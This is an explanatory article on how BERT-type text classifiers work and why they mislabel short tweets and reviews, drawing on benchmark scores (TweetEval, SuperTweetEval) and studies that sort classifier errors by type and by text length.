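# Why BERT-type classifiers mislabel short social-media posts

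## How a BERT-type classifier labels a post

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. For social-media posts, the labels may be positive, neutral and negative, a set of emotions, or abusive and harmless. Since 2018, a common tool has been the BERT-type classifier, a neural network that has already learned about language from a large body of text, with a small output layer added to give each label a probability. BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the original model in *BERT* (2018), and close relatives such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa followed.

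BERT-type classifiers often mislabel many kinds of short posts. The usual explanation is that the posts are too short or "lack context", a phrase that covers several different problems. To tell these problems apart, it helps to know what the classifier computes, what text it learned from and how researchers score it.

Most of the research uses posts from Twitter. The platform has had the name X since 2023, but the papers still speak of tweets.

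### What counts as a short text

There is no official length cut-off for short texts. Karl and Scherp (2022), in *Transformers are Short-text Classifiers*, take them to be one or two sentences long. Their 10,000 tweets average 11.64 tokens (a token here is roughly a word or a punctuation mark), their movie-review texts about 20 and their questions about 10. They also include news stories averaging 65.72 tokens, mainly for comparison, and say that this is not a classical short-text case.

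Tweets in other collections are somewhat longer. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of seven tasks: sentiment, emotion, irony, hate speech, offensive language, stance (whether the author is for or against something) and guessing which emoji a tweet contained. Average length ranges from 14.3 tokens in the emoji task to 28.4 in the offensive-language task, and most tweets are a single sentence.

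### One post through the model

Suppose somebody posts "My new GPU died after two days, great job guys". Most people would read this ten-word post about a broken graphics processor as a complaint with a sarcastic ending. The classifier has to label it negative, neutral or positive, the same three labels used by Hugging Face's tweet classifier *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis*.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the post into subwords. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 whole words and word fragments. The tokenizer separates words at spaces and punctuation. For each word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, cuts that off and repeats the process on the rest, as Song and Zhou explain in *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System* (2021). Common words stay whole, but the version of BERT that ignores capitals has no entry for "GPU" and splits it into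 "gp" and "##u", as Hugging Face's *Tokenizer summary* shows. The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

The post therefore becomes twelve subwords: my, new, gp, ##u, died, after, two, days, the comma, great, job, and guys. Splitting lets the model handle words that its vocabulary lacks, though a typo can break a familiar word into odd pieces. BERT also adds a CLS (for "classification") token at the front and a separator token at the end, bringing the total to fourteen.

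BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, or 510 without the two special ones, so the GPU post fills under 3 percent of the space. TweetEval tweets average between 22.4 and 41.9 subwords with RoBERTa's tokenizer, which would fill 4 to 8 percent. Software usually fills the unused positions with zeros. In a 2020 example on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the sentence "This is an amazing movie!" becomes eight numbers followed by zeros up to a fixed length of 128. A second row of ones and zeros marks which positions hold real text.

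Some documents have the opposite problem and are too long for BERT, so part of the text has to be cut. In *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019) report that this affects 12.69 percent of the film reviews in one standard collection. Tweets of ordinary length are short enough for BERT to process in full.

Next, BERT turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller standard version, BERT-base. This starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to (BERT can take two texts at once). At this point, the token vector for "great" is the same whether the post is about a broken graphics card or a wedding.

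Attention changes that. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the network design behind BERT, around this operation. For every token the model computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update "great", it multiplies the query of "great" with the key of each token in the post, its own included, and gets one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the keys' length, which keeps them from growing so large that training stalls. It then converts them into weights that add up to one. The new vector for "great" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole post at once:

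Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into weights. If "died" received a large weight in the update of "great", the new vector for "great" would include a lot of information from "died".

BERT-base runs twelve such attention operations in parallel in each of its twelve layers. For the GPU post, each operation involves 14 × 14 = 196 weights. Any token can draw on tokens to its left or right, so "died" can also take information from "great", which would be impossible in a strictly left-to-right model. But attention covers only the tokens in the input, so if the post was a reply, the message it answered has no effect unless someone adds it. Barbieri and colleagues also delete web links and anonymise user names before the tweets enter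 the model.

The repeated layers make the classifier more accurate. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of each layer in turn, the error rate on film reviews fell from 11.07 percent with the first layer to 5.42 percent with the last.

After the last layer, the classifier sets aside the vectors of the individual words and keeps only the one for the CLS token. Through attention this vector has gathered information from the whole post, and it serves as the summary. The output layer multiplies it by a table of weights W with one row per label, which produces one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

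p(c | h) = softmax(Wh)

where h is the CLS vector and c a label. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With made-up scores for the GPU post:

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.275 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.112 |
| Positive | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.613 |
| Total | | 12.06 | 1.000 |

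The classifier picks the label with the highest probability, so it would call the complaint positive. The probabilities always add up to one, and a post that fits none of the labels, or that nobody could label without knowing more, still gets one of the three.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The numbers inside the model come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words in ordinary, unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced 80 percent of those with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random token, and left the remaining 10 percent unchanged. The model then had to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. If "died" is hidden in the GPU post, for example, the model has to predict it from "new", "after two days" and the other words. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed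 another in the source or came from somewhere else.

BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words, without lists and tables) and BookCorpus (800 million words), which Microsoft's *bert base uncased* page describes as 11,038 unpublished books. RoBERTa uses nearly the same network, trained for longer on ten times as much text. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists over 160 gigabytes: BERT's original 16, plus 76 of news articles, 38 of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 31 of story-like text from the web. RoBERTa's training also drops the passage-guessing exercise. Barbieri and colleagues count this as an advantage for tweets, which rarely have a second sentence. RoBERTa also replaces BERT's vocabulary with 50,000 subwords built from bytes, which can encode any string, including emoji, without an "unknown" token.

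RoBERTa's 38 gigabytes of "Reddit data" contain the web pages that Reddit users linked to, not the users' own comments, which are a different sort of writing. Barbieri and colleagues therefore seem generous in suggesting that this data gives RoBERTa some familiarity with internet slang. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa was pretrained on a collection of tweets, a gap that models such as BERTweet try to fill.

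BERT-type models are also pretrained on long texts. Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa only full-length inputs of up to 512 tokens. When they pretrained BERT on pairs of single sentences instead of longer passages, its results on later tasks got worse. Even on SST-2, a set of film-review snippets about 20 tokens long, accuracy fell from 92.9 to 92.1 percent. The loss is small, but it suggests that a model for short texts does not need to be pretrained on short texts.

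Fine-tuning, the second stage, adjusts the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. The output layer starts untrained. For three labels it has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, against roughly 110 million in the rest of BERT-base, and fine-tuning changes the output layer and the rest of the model together. For each example, the training procedure computes a penalty and shifts the weights a little to reduce it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the correct label for the GPU post is negative, the penalty is −ln(0.275), about 1.29. If the classifier had given negative a probability of 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.11.

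The weight shifts in fine-tuning have to be small. Sun and colleagues found that too high a learning rate, which sets the size of each shift, erased what the model had learned in pretraining. Training failed at 4e-4, twenty times the rate they settled on. Fine-tuning also makes the CLS vector useful. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

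There is far less labelled data than pretraining text. TweetEval has 45,389 training tweets for sentiment, 3,257 for emotion and 355 for stance on climate change. The classifier learns about sarcasm or graphics cards mostly during pretraining, but it learns what counts as "negative" during fine-tuning, from the judgments of the people who labelled the tweets.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

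To score a classifier, researchers compare its labels with those that people gave to a set of test posts. A confusion table counts each combination. Here is an invented one for 1,000 posts, 50 of them abusive:

| | Actually harmless | Actually abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier says harmless | 945 | 45 | 990 |
| Classifier says abusive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts with the correct label, which here is (945 + 5) / 1,000, or 95 percent. A program that called every post harmless would reach the same high score.

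Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. Precision for "abusive" is the share of posts labelled abusive that are abusive, here 5 of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier labels abusive, here 5 of 50, or 0.10. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. It is 0.17 for "abusive" and 0.97 for "harmless". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, here 0.57, so the 50 abusive posts count as much as the 950 harmless ones.

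Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that some papers use "macro-F1" for another formula, which first averages precision and recall over the labels and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the table above, this formula gives 0.62 instead of 0.57, and in extreme cases the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. The formula that gives 0.57 is more common.

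Macro-F1 also depends on how common each label is in the test set. If the same classifier is tested on 950 abusive and 950 harmless posts and still catches one abusive post in ten, it labels 95 abusive posts correctly and raises the same 5 false alarms. Its precision for "abusive" therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.95. Some tweet test sets have an artificial mix of labels. For example, the original competition's organisers balanced the irony tweets now in TweetEval to make the task easier.

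TweetEval uses macro-F1 for four of its seven tasks. For irony it reports the F1 of the ironic label alone, for stance the average F1 of "in favour" and "against", and for sentiment the recall averaged over the three labels, on which random guessing would score about 0.33. Scores on different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

### Candidate explanations for the errors

Researchers have proposed six main explanations for wrong labels on short posts, and more than one can apply to the same post. The simplest is length, since a dozen words may hold too few clues to settle the label. The second is missing context, where the necessary information lies outside the post, for instance in the message it replies to. The third is label disagreement, where careful people with the same information choose different labels, so there is no single right answer to score against. The fourth is unfamiliar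 spelling and vocabulary, such as typos, slang, hashtags and emoji, which may be too rare in the pretraining text for the model to have learned what they mean. The fifth is language drift, where the words, topics and meanings in posts change over time, so old training data fits new posts less well. The sixth is that the classifier may rely on a cue word, a single word or symbol that decides the label whatever surrounds it, as "great" might in the post about the GPU.

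## How often tweets are mislabelled, and what the errors look like

A BERT-type classifier's error rate on tweets depends heavily on the task. On TweetEval, scores in 2020 ranged from 31 out of 100 for predicting an emoji to 80 for detecting offensive language. SuperTweetEval followed in 2023 with a wider range of tasks. Researchers still use the data from both, although the models tested are now dated. Because the scores don't show what kinds of posts are mislabelled, a few teams have read misclassified posts one by one and sorted them into types.

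### TweetEval

Until 2020, tweet classifiers were hard to compare because teams used different datasets and split them differently. Barbieri and colleagues then put seven existing datasets into one format and fixed which tweets are used for training, for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and for the final test. All seven datasets come from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, and date from 2016 to 2019.

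| Task | What the classifier decides | Labels | Training tweets | Test tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Which common emoji the tweet contained | 20 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Emotion | Anger, joy, sadness or optimism | 4 | 3,257 | 1,421 |
| Hate speech | Hateful towards immigrants or women, or not | 2 | 9,000 | 2,970 |
| Irony | Ironic or not | 2 | 2,862 | 784 |
| Offensive language | Offensive or not | 2 | 11,916 | 860 |
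| Sentiment | Positive, neutral or negative | 3 | 45,389 | 11,906 |
| Stance | For, against or neither | 3 | 2,620 | 1,249 |

The stance task consists of five small tasks, on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, each with its own training set of 355 to 620 tweets.

Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller standard version of RoBERTa, three times on each task and averaged the results. They compared it with three older kinds of classifier. The SVM (support vector machine) learns a weight for each word and each short sequence of words or letters. fastText is a very fast classifier that works with vectors for words and pieces of words. The BLSTM is a neural network that goes through the tweet word by word in both directions. These are the test scores out of 100:

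| Task | SVM | fastText | BLSTM | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 29.3 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| Emotion | 64.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 76.1 |
| Hate speech | 36.7 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| Irony | 61.7 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 59.7 |
| Offensive language | 52.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 79.5 |
| Sentiment | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Stance | 67.3 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 68.0 |

Only the sentiment score converts directly into an error rate, because it is an average of the recall for each label. RoBERTa-base scores 71.3, which means it mislabels about 29 percent of each label's tweets on average.

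RoBERTa-base beats the best older classifier by 6 to 10 points on emotion, offensive language and sentiment. It beats the SVM by less than two points on emoji and stance. It scores lower than fastText on irony (by 3.4 points) and hate speech (by 4.0 points), and lower than the BLSTM on both.

The two losses need careful interpretation because the older models had an advantage in training data. fastText and the BLSTM started from word vectors that Barbieri and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets, while RoBERTa-base had no tweet collection in its pretraining. RoBERTa-base's irony score was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 5 points over the three runs. On the validation tweets it scored 73.7 on irony against fastText's 62.7, but on the test tweets its score fell by 14 points while fastText's stayed about the same. Barbieri and colleagues suggest that irony on social media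 may differ from irony in ordinary text.

### Why the scores differ so much between tasks

Part of the spread comes from the number of labels. Random guessing among 20 equally common emoji would score about 5, so 30.9 is much better than chance. With two labels, random guessing scores close to 50 unless one label is rare, so the hate-speech score of 46.6 is about chance level. But the classifier had scored 76.5 on the validation tweets, which date from a different period than the test tweets.

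Another problem with the emoji task is that the "correct" label is whichever emoji the tweet's author used. More than 42 percent of the tweets carry one of the three most frequent emoji, and for many tweets several emoji would fit equally well. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Emoji Prediction*, fine-tuned BERT on tweets from celebrities' accounts and examined its mistakes. They still found noise in the labels, and point out that people sometimes hit the wrong emoji or add one unrelated to the text. For "even when i m early i m late", BERT's first guess was wrong, but its top five guesses were all emoji for negative or disappointed feelings, which fits the tweet.

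Ma and colleagues also prepared their data in a way that made some errors unavoidable. If a tweet contained several emoji, they copied it and labelled each copy with a different one. A classifier that gives the same text the same answer can then be right on only one of the copies. With 20 emoji, BERT picked the right one 54.7 percent of the time and had it among its first five guesses 76.2 percent of the time. The figures for larger sets vary strangely, from 43.1 percent with 50 emoji to 77.9 with 100 and 38.3 with 150, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

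The amount of training data also matters, though not consistently. TweetEval has far fewer emoji tweets than the original competition because Twitter's rules on sharing data limited the benchmark to 50,000 training and validation tweets. Barbieri and colleagues attribute the low score to this limit, but the best system in the competition had about ten times as much training data and scored only 36.0. The emotion task has one of the smaller training sets and one of the highest scores.

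The emotion score probably depends a lot on how Barbieri and colleagues chose the tweets. In the original competition, a tweet could carry any number of 11 emotions. They kept only tweets with a single emotion, and only the four most common emotions. This removed tweets with mixed feelings, which are presumably among the hardest to classify. SuperTweetEval went back to the version with 11 emotions, and RoBERTa-base scored 55.3 on it instead of 76.1. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the 11-emotion version also includes rarer emotions, but the 21-point gap shows how much the choice of tweets can change a score.

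### SuperTweetEval

Antypas, Ushio and colleagues (2023), in *SUPERTWEETEVAL*, assembled twelve tasks with 255,170 tweets in total. Seven of them ask for labels:

- sentiment towards a named target, on a five-point scale
- emotion, with 11 emotions that can occur together
- topic, with 19 broad subjects such as sports or music
- hate speech, with eight labels that include the group under attack
- emoji, with 100 to choose from
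- whether a word has the same meaning in two tweets from different periods
- whether a definition fits a name or phrase in a tweet

The remaining tasks are finding names in a tweet, rating how intimate a tweet is, rating how similar two tweets are, answering a question about a tweet and writing a question about a tweet.

The best model overall was the large version of TimeLM, a RoBERTa model further pretrained on tweets, which averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average covers only ten tasks because Antypas and colleagues did not run the RoBERTa-type models on question answering or question writing. The table below gives its scores out of 100 on the seven labelling tasks. The last column shows the score of a program that always gives the same answer, which is usually the most common label.

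| Task | Measure | RoBERTa-base | TimeLM-large | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and definition | Accuracy | 83.2 | 85.3 | 50.0 |
| Hate speech | Average of two F1 scores | 71.1 | 82.5 | 35.5 |
| Word meaning | Accuracy | 65.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Topic | Macro-F1 | 45.3 | 58.8 | 2.3 |
| Emotion | Macro-F1 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 4.6 |
| Sentiment | 1 minus average error | 50.8 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
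| Emoji | Correct emoji in first five guesses | 31.6 | 35.6 | 8.6 |

These scores are even harder to compare with one another than TweetEval's. RoBERTa-base scores higher on word meaning than on topics, but its word-meaning score is less than two points above that of a program that ignores the tweets. TimeLM's sentiment score of 54.7 means that its answers are off by an average of 0.45 of a step on the five-point scale, counting each label equally. These errors are fairly small, since they are mostly between neighbouring labels such as "positive" and "strongly positive".

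The hate-speech score of 82.5 also can't be compared directly with the 46.6 that RoBERTa-base scored in TweetEval, because it comes from different tweets, with different labels and a measure that gives half its weight to the simple choice between hateful and harmless. Antypas and colleagues did not measure human performance on the twelve tasks, saying that such estimates are often unreliable, so it is unclear how far a score like 58.5 on emotion is below the possible maximum.

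### Scores since then

TweetEval is still in use. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports testing three LLMs as labellers on six of its seven tasks. The scores of plain BERT-type models on it have hardly changed. In 2020 Barbieri and colleagues reported an average of 61.3 over the seven tasks for RoBERTa-base. *Confidence Optimization for Probabilistic Encoding* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 61.2 for RoBERTa and 59.8 for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning, using figures from an earlier study with five runs per task.

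Xia and colleagues wanted to improve on this without changing the pretrained model. Their method represents each post as a range of possible vectors, described by an average and a spread, rather than as a single vector. During training, it draws one vector at random from this range, and an extra penalty pulls the average towards the centre of the correct label. Training on slightly different vectors for the same post is meant to help the classifier generalise.

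With this method RoBERTa reached an average of 65.9, about the level Barbieri and colleagues had reached in 2020 by continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on tweets. Two thirds of the gain came from hate speech, which rose from 45.5 to 58.3, and irony, which rose from 58.0 to 67.5. These were the two tasks on which RoBERTa-base had lost to fastText. Sentiment, the task with the most training data, rose only from 71.8 to 72.9, so on average across the sentiment labels, the model still mislabelled at least a quarter of each label's tweets.

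Fine-tuned classifiers can still outperform current LLMs. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found that RoBERTa-large scores from 2023 beat the best of 19 LLMs working without examples on 9 of 17 social-science labelling tasks.

### Stance tweets: 129 errors

Samih and Darwish (2020), in *A Few Topical Tweets are Enough for Effective Stance Detection*, read every tweet that their classifier got wrong in one experiment. They had fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model to classify Twitter users by their side on eight American controversies, including gun control, vaccines and Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. On average, the test users had written fewer than two tweets on the topic. BERT labelled each tweet separately, and the researchers averaged its probabilities to decide each user's side. This method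 was right for about nine users in ten.

The 129 mislabelled tweets fell into four types. The published counts add up to 128, so one tweet is missing somewhere.

| Type | Tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained: the stance is clear, but BERT missed it | 52 | "$200 million a year could reverse climate change" |
| Vague: no clear clue to the stance | 48 | "following the senate confirmation vote" |
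| Quoting the other side: the user takes over the opponents' language | 24 | "this is a real crisis at the border" |
| Sarcasm | 4 | A joke about Hitler crossing the border into Poland |

The errors on the 48 vague tweets are partly due to how Samih and Darwish made the labels. An annotator who knew US politics labelled users rather than individual tweets, and searched a user's other tweets for clues if those on the topic were inconclusive. BERT did not get this extra information. Nobody could tell from "following the senate confirmation vote" alone whether its author supported Kavanaugh, so more than a third of these errors belong with the missing-context problem and are little evidence of how well BERT understands language.

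The largest type, "unexplained", covers errors the readers could not explain. One possible cause is the training data. Samih and Darwish labelled the training users automatically by whom they retweeted, then gave each tweet the label of the user who wrote it. BERT therefore also learned from tweets that did not express the stance in their label.

### Financial tweets: 384 errors

Xing, Malandri and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Sentiment Analysis*, studied posts from StockTwits, a platform where investors can mark their own posts as bullish (expecting a price to rise) or bearish (expecting it to fall). These labels come from the person who knows best what the post meant, but when Xing and colleagues checked them by hand, they found some posts almost impossible to judge without the author's mark.

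In a test of eight methods on 6,218 posts, BERT got 76.9 percent right, the same as a simple SVM. Since 73 percent of the posts were bullish, a program that labelled every post bullish would have scored within four points of both. BERT reached 95.7 percent on Yelp reviews, which are longer, but that classifier also had 560,000 training examples rather than 14,457, and its labels were evenly balanced. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to text length.

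Xing and colleagues collected 384 posts that most of the eight methods mislabelled: 237 bullish posts that at most three methods got right, and 147 bearish posts that all eight got wrong. They described six features of these posts and also counted how often each feature occurs across all the test posts.

| Feature | Example or explanation | Share of the 384 errors | Share of test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
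| Unspecified aspect | Several companies or topics in one post, with different opinions | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Unrecognised words | "EOW" for end of week, or trading jargon | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| Dependent opinion | The author agrees or disagrees with other people's view | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| Rhetoric | "What recession?!", sarcasm, personification | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Irrealis mood | "would be amazing if it touch 210 tomorrow" | 5.7% | 1.8% |
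| External reference | "200 tomorrow", when the reader needs today's price | 5.2% | 2.0% |

The last column allows a comparison between the errors and ordinary posts, which a plain list of error types would not. Unrecognised words rank second among the apparent causes of error, but they are nearly as common in ordinary posts, so the eight methods probably handled many of them well enough. An unclear target is seven times as common among the errors as in the test posts. In one such post, the poster writes that Allergan should worry about its product becoming obsolete. The post is about Allergan's competitor Soliton, for which this is good news, and the poster had marked it as bullish.

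In several of these types, the post contains all the information a reader needs to label it. "Would be amazing if it touch 210 tomorrow" is pessimistic because the author doesn't believe the price will get there, but a classifier that reacts to "amazing" will label it bullish. To label "200 tomorrow" correctly, however, the classifier would also need the share price at the time of the post, which was 219.62.

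The shares add up to 53 percent, so even if no post has two of the features, at least 180 of the 384 errors have none.

### Opinions that a review only implies

A customer can complain about a phone company without using any negative word, for instance by saying that a call took four attempts. Shih, Tseng and colleagues (2021), in *What confuses BERT?*, built a dataset of telecom reviews from social media and marked the ones that imply an opinion without stating it. The two BERT models they compared handled stated opinions competently but were unreliable on implied ones.

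They then read through the mistakes and used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of an error. Errors were more likely in posts that mentioned several targets or contained contrast words such as "but", sarcasm or rhetorical questions. The depth of a sentence's grammatical structure made no difference.

Shih and colleagues also found that the difficult features were unrelated to the probability that the softmax step assigned to BERT's chosen label. A common safeguard is to have people check only the posts whose chosen label has a low probability, so posts with sarcasm or several targets would often go unchecked.

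### The texts that no classifier got right

The most careful sorting of errors so far uses reviews instead of tweets. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) used one set of Amazon product reviews, averaging 33 words, and two sets of film-review snippets, averaging 19. They fine-tuned BERT on each set and also fed its vectors to four other classifiers. They then drew 60 texts per set, 180 in total, from those that all five classifiers got wrong. This test is less strict than it sounds, because the five share the same BERT vectors and their overall scores differ by less than half a point on each set.

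Eight people with a background in computer science or linguistics did the sorting, and four of them read each text. They first decided whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Then they chose one of six reasons:

- sarcasm, which here includes humour and metaphor
- ambivalence, where good and bad opinions balance each other
- too few clues in the text
- a wrong prediction although the clues are there
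- a wrong label in the dataset
- none of these

The readers blamed the label in 34 of the 180 texts, or 33 percent of those from the Amazon reviews, 17 percent from one film set and 7 percent from the other. One customer wrote that a rope "completely broke off after a couple of months", but the review has a positive label. The Amazon labels come from star ratings, so the customer may have given four stars in spite of the rope, or clicked on the wrong number. These percentages cover only the hardest errors. The share of wrong labels in the whole datasets must be much lower, since BERT agrees with 94 percent of the Amazon labels.

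Ambivalence was the main cause of errors in the product reviews, at 30 percent. Sarcasm was rare there but accounted for more than 23 percent of the film-review errors. In all three sets, at least a quarter of the mislabelled texts contained enough clues for the right label. The readers sorted 52 of these texts again into ten finer types. More than half of those from the product reviews involved comparisons or contrasts, and a third of those from one of the film sets required knowledge of the world, such as who the director Jean-Luc Godard is.

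### How far the categories agree

Classifiers mislabel posts with more than one target or opinion in the studies of financial tweets, telecom reviews and product reviews. All four studies list sarcasm as a source of error. Every study that counted its errors also has a sizeable group that either fit no category or occur on text that seems clear enough.

The frequencies differ between studies, however, and often cannot be compared. Sarcasm makes up 3 percent of the stance errors and over 23 percent of the film-review errors. Part of this difference is probably real, since film critics like to be witty. But de Andrade and colleagues also count metaphors as sarcasm, while Xing and colleagues group sarcasm with rhetorical questions. A tweet that Samih and Darwish would call vague might count as an external reference in the financial study.

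Readers can also disagree about which type an error belongs to. One reader might file the invented post from the previous section, "My new GPU died after two days, great job guys", under sarcasm, and another under contrast, because it has a bad part and a good part. Someone who thinks the writer is sincerely thanking the repair staff might even say the label is wrong. Samih and Darwish list a tweet ending in "I am DJ" as an unexplained error about the politician Ilhan Omar, which means they treat its stance as clear, but many readers would call the tweet vague.

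Only de Andrade and colleagues measured how often their readers agreed. They report a consensus on which of six reasons applied for 151 of the 180 texts, or 84 percent. But they count a consensus even when only two of the four readers choose the same reason and the other two disagree with them and with each other. Four people picking from six options at random would meet this rule 65 percent of the time. The agreement on whether the model or the label was at fault is more convincing. For the Amazon reviews, all four readers gave the same answer on 33 of 60 texts, where random choice among the three options would give about two.

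Even high agreement would not prove that the chosen reason caused the error. The readers saw the model's label and the dataset's label before looking for an explanation, and it is easy to find something unusual in a post once you know the classifier failed on it. Xing and colleagues partly guard against this by counting the same features in ordinary posts. A firmer test is to change only one property of the posts, such as their length, and see whether the errors change.

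## Whether short length by itself lowers accuracy

Papers on short posts often attribute errors to length. *Analyzing Gender Polarity in Short Social Media Texts with BERT* (2024), for instance, concludes that models like BERT are "mostly not as great when it comes to shorter texts". But the accuracy figures it reports compare tweets with and without emoji and user mentions, not tweets of different lengths.

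The effect of length is hard to isolate because short posts differ from long documents in other ways. Their language is more informal, they often belong to a conversation that the classifier isn't given, and researchers tend to use them for hard tasks such as detecting irony and stance.

### Counting clues

The usual argument for a length effect is that each word is a clue to the label, so a longer text has more clues to outvote the misleading ones. Suppose there are two labels, each clue points to the correct one 70 percent of the time, the clues are independent of each other, and the classifier goes with the majority. With three clues, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 0.784. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

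| Clues | Majority is right | Gain per added clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | |
| 3 | 78.4% | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 2.6 points |
| 9 | 90.1% | 1.6 points |

Under these assumptions, posts with three clues would be mislabeled more than twice as often as posts with nine. The benefit of extra words shrinks quickly, so length should matter most for very short texts.

The assumptions are weak, though, because clues in a post are rarely independent. They come from the same author in the same mood. If the author of "great job guys, love the service" is being sarcastic, "great" and "love" both mislead. If one post in ten is sarcastic and all its positive words mislead, a classifier that counts positive words can't exceed 90 percent accuracy, however long the posts are.

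Clues also differ in strength, and one word can be enough to determine the label. If a post has one word that is right 95 percent of the time and two others that are right 70 percent of the time, a plain majority vote would be right 88.9 percent of the time, which is worse than following the strong word alone. A better rule gives each clue a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the clue is right. The strong word then has a weight of 2.94 and the weak ones 0.85 each, so it would take four opposing weak clues to outweigh it. Fine-tuning teaches BERT to give some words more influence than others, so a post with one strong word may gain little from being longer.

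### Texts of four to six words

If shortness alone made texts hard to classify, the problem should be obvious in texts of only a few words. Karl and Scherp built two datasets of such texts. NICE contains entries from an international classification of goods and services, averaging 3.75 tokens. STOPS contains Amazon product descriptions and Yelp business names, averaging 5.64 tokens. Each dataset has one version with only two labels, good and service, and another with narrower categories, 45 for NICE and 41 for STOPS.

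| Dataset | Labels | Average training texts per label | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 2 | 3,358 | 99.7% |
| NICE | 45 | 149 | 72.8% |
| STOPS | 2 | 70,119 | 99.9% |
| STOPS | 41 | 3,420 | 89.4% |

The two NICE versions use the same texts, so length can't explain the 27-point difference between them. The version with 45 labels requires finer distinctions and has far fewer training examples per label. BERT does much better on STOPS, which has almost as many labels. STOPS texts are two tokens longer, but the dataset also has 23 times as many training texts per label, and its categories may be easier to tell apart.

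The near-perfect scores with two labels show that a few words can be enough to classify a text. WideMLP, a simple network that ignores word order, also reaches 96.8 percent on the two-label version of NICE, so individual words must be enough to classify most of the texts. The STOPS result is weaker evidence because all the goods come from Amazon and all the services from Yelp, so a classifier only has to distinguish product descriptions from business names.

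Training settings also affect accuracy. ERNIE 2.0, another BERT-type model, scored 45.6 percent on the 45 NICE categories with settings from an earlier paper and 67.7 percent after Karl and Scherp tuned them. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which usually beat BERT, scored 66.1 and 59.4 percent. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from fine-tuning a large model on about 150 examples per label. Karl and Scherp didn't test longer descriptions, so we don't know how much they would have helped.

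### Sorting one dataset by length

Another approach is to compare error rates on short and long test posts from the same dataset. Two studies did this for BERT-type classifiers on social-media posts, and neither found that short posts were the main problem.

Kalra and Zubiaga (2021), in *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks*, trained two classifiers on tweets and tested them on tweets and on posts from Gab, a social network that allows up to 3,000 characters. One classifier decided whether a post was sexist, and the other chose between "non-sexist" and five types of sexism. Both added a small network to BERT.

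| Characters in the post | Test posts | Correct, two labels | Correct, six labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 683 | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| 101 to 250 | 965 | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| 251 to 500 | 536 | 76.7% | 53.0% |
| Over 500 | 24 | 87.5% | 75.0% |

The last row covers too few posts to mean much. Among the other three groups, accuracy on both tasks is highest for the shortest posts. On the six-label task, the 13-point gap between the shortest and longest of these groups is too large to be chance.

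But the short posts may have had easier labels. The six-label classifier recognised 73 percent of the non-sexist posts and only 35 to 54 percent of the posts in each sexist category. If short posts were more often non-sexist, the classifier would label them more accurately for that reason alone. Kalra and Zubiaga don't break the labels down by length, and they say a firm answer would need balanced data.

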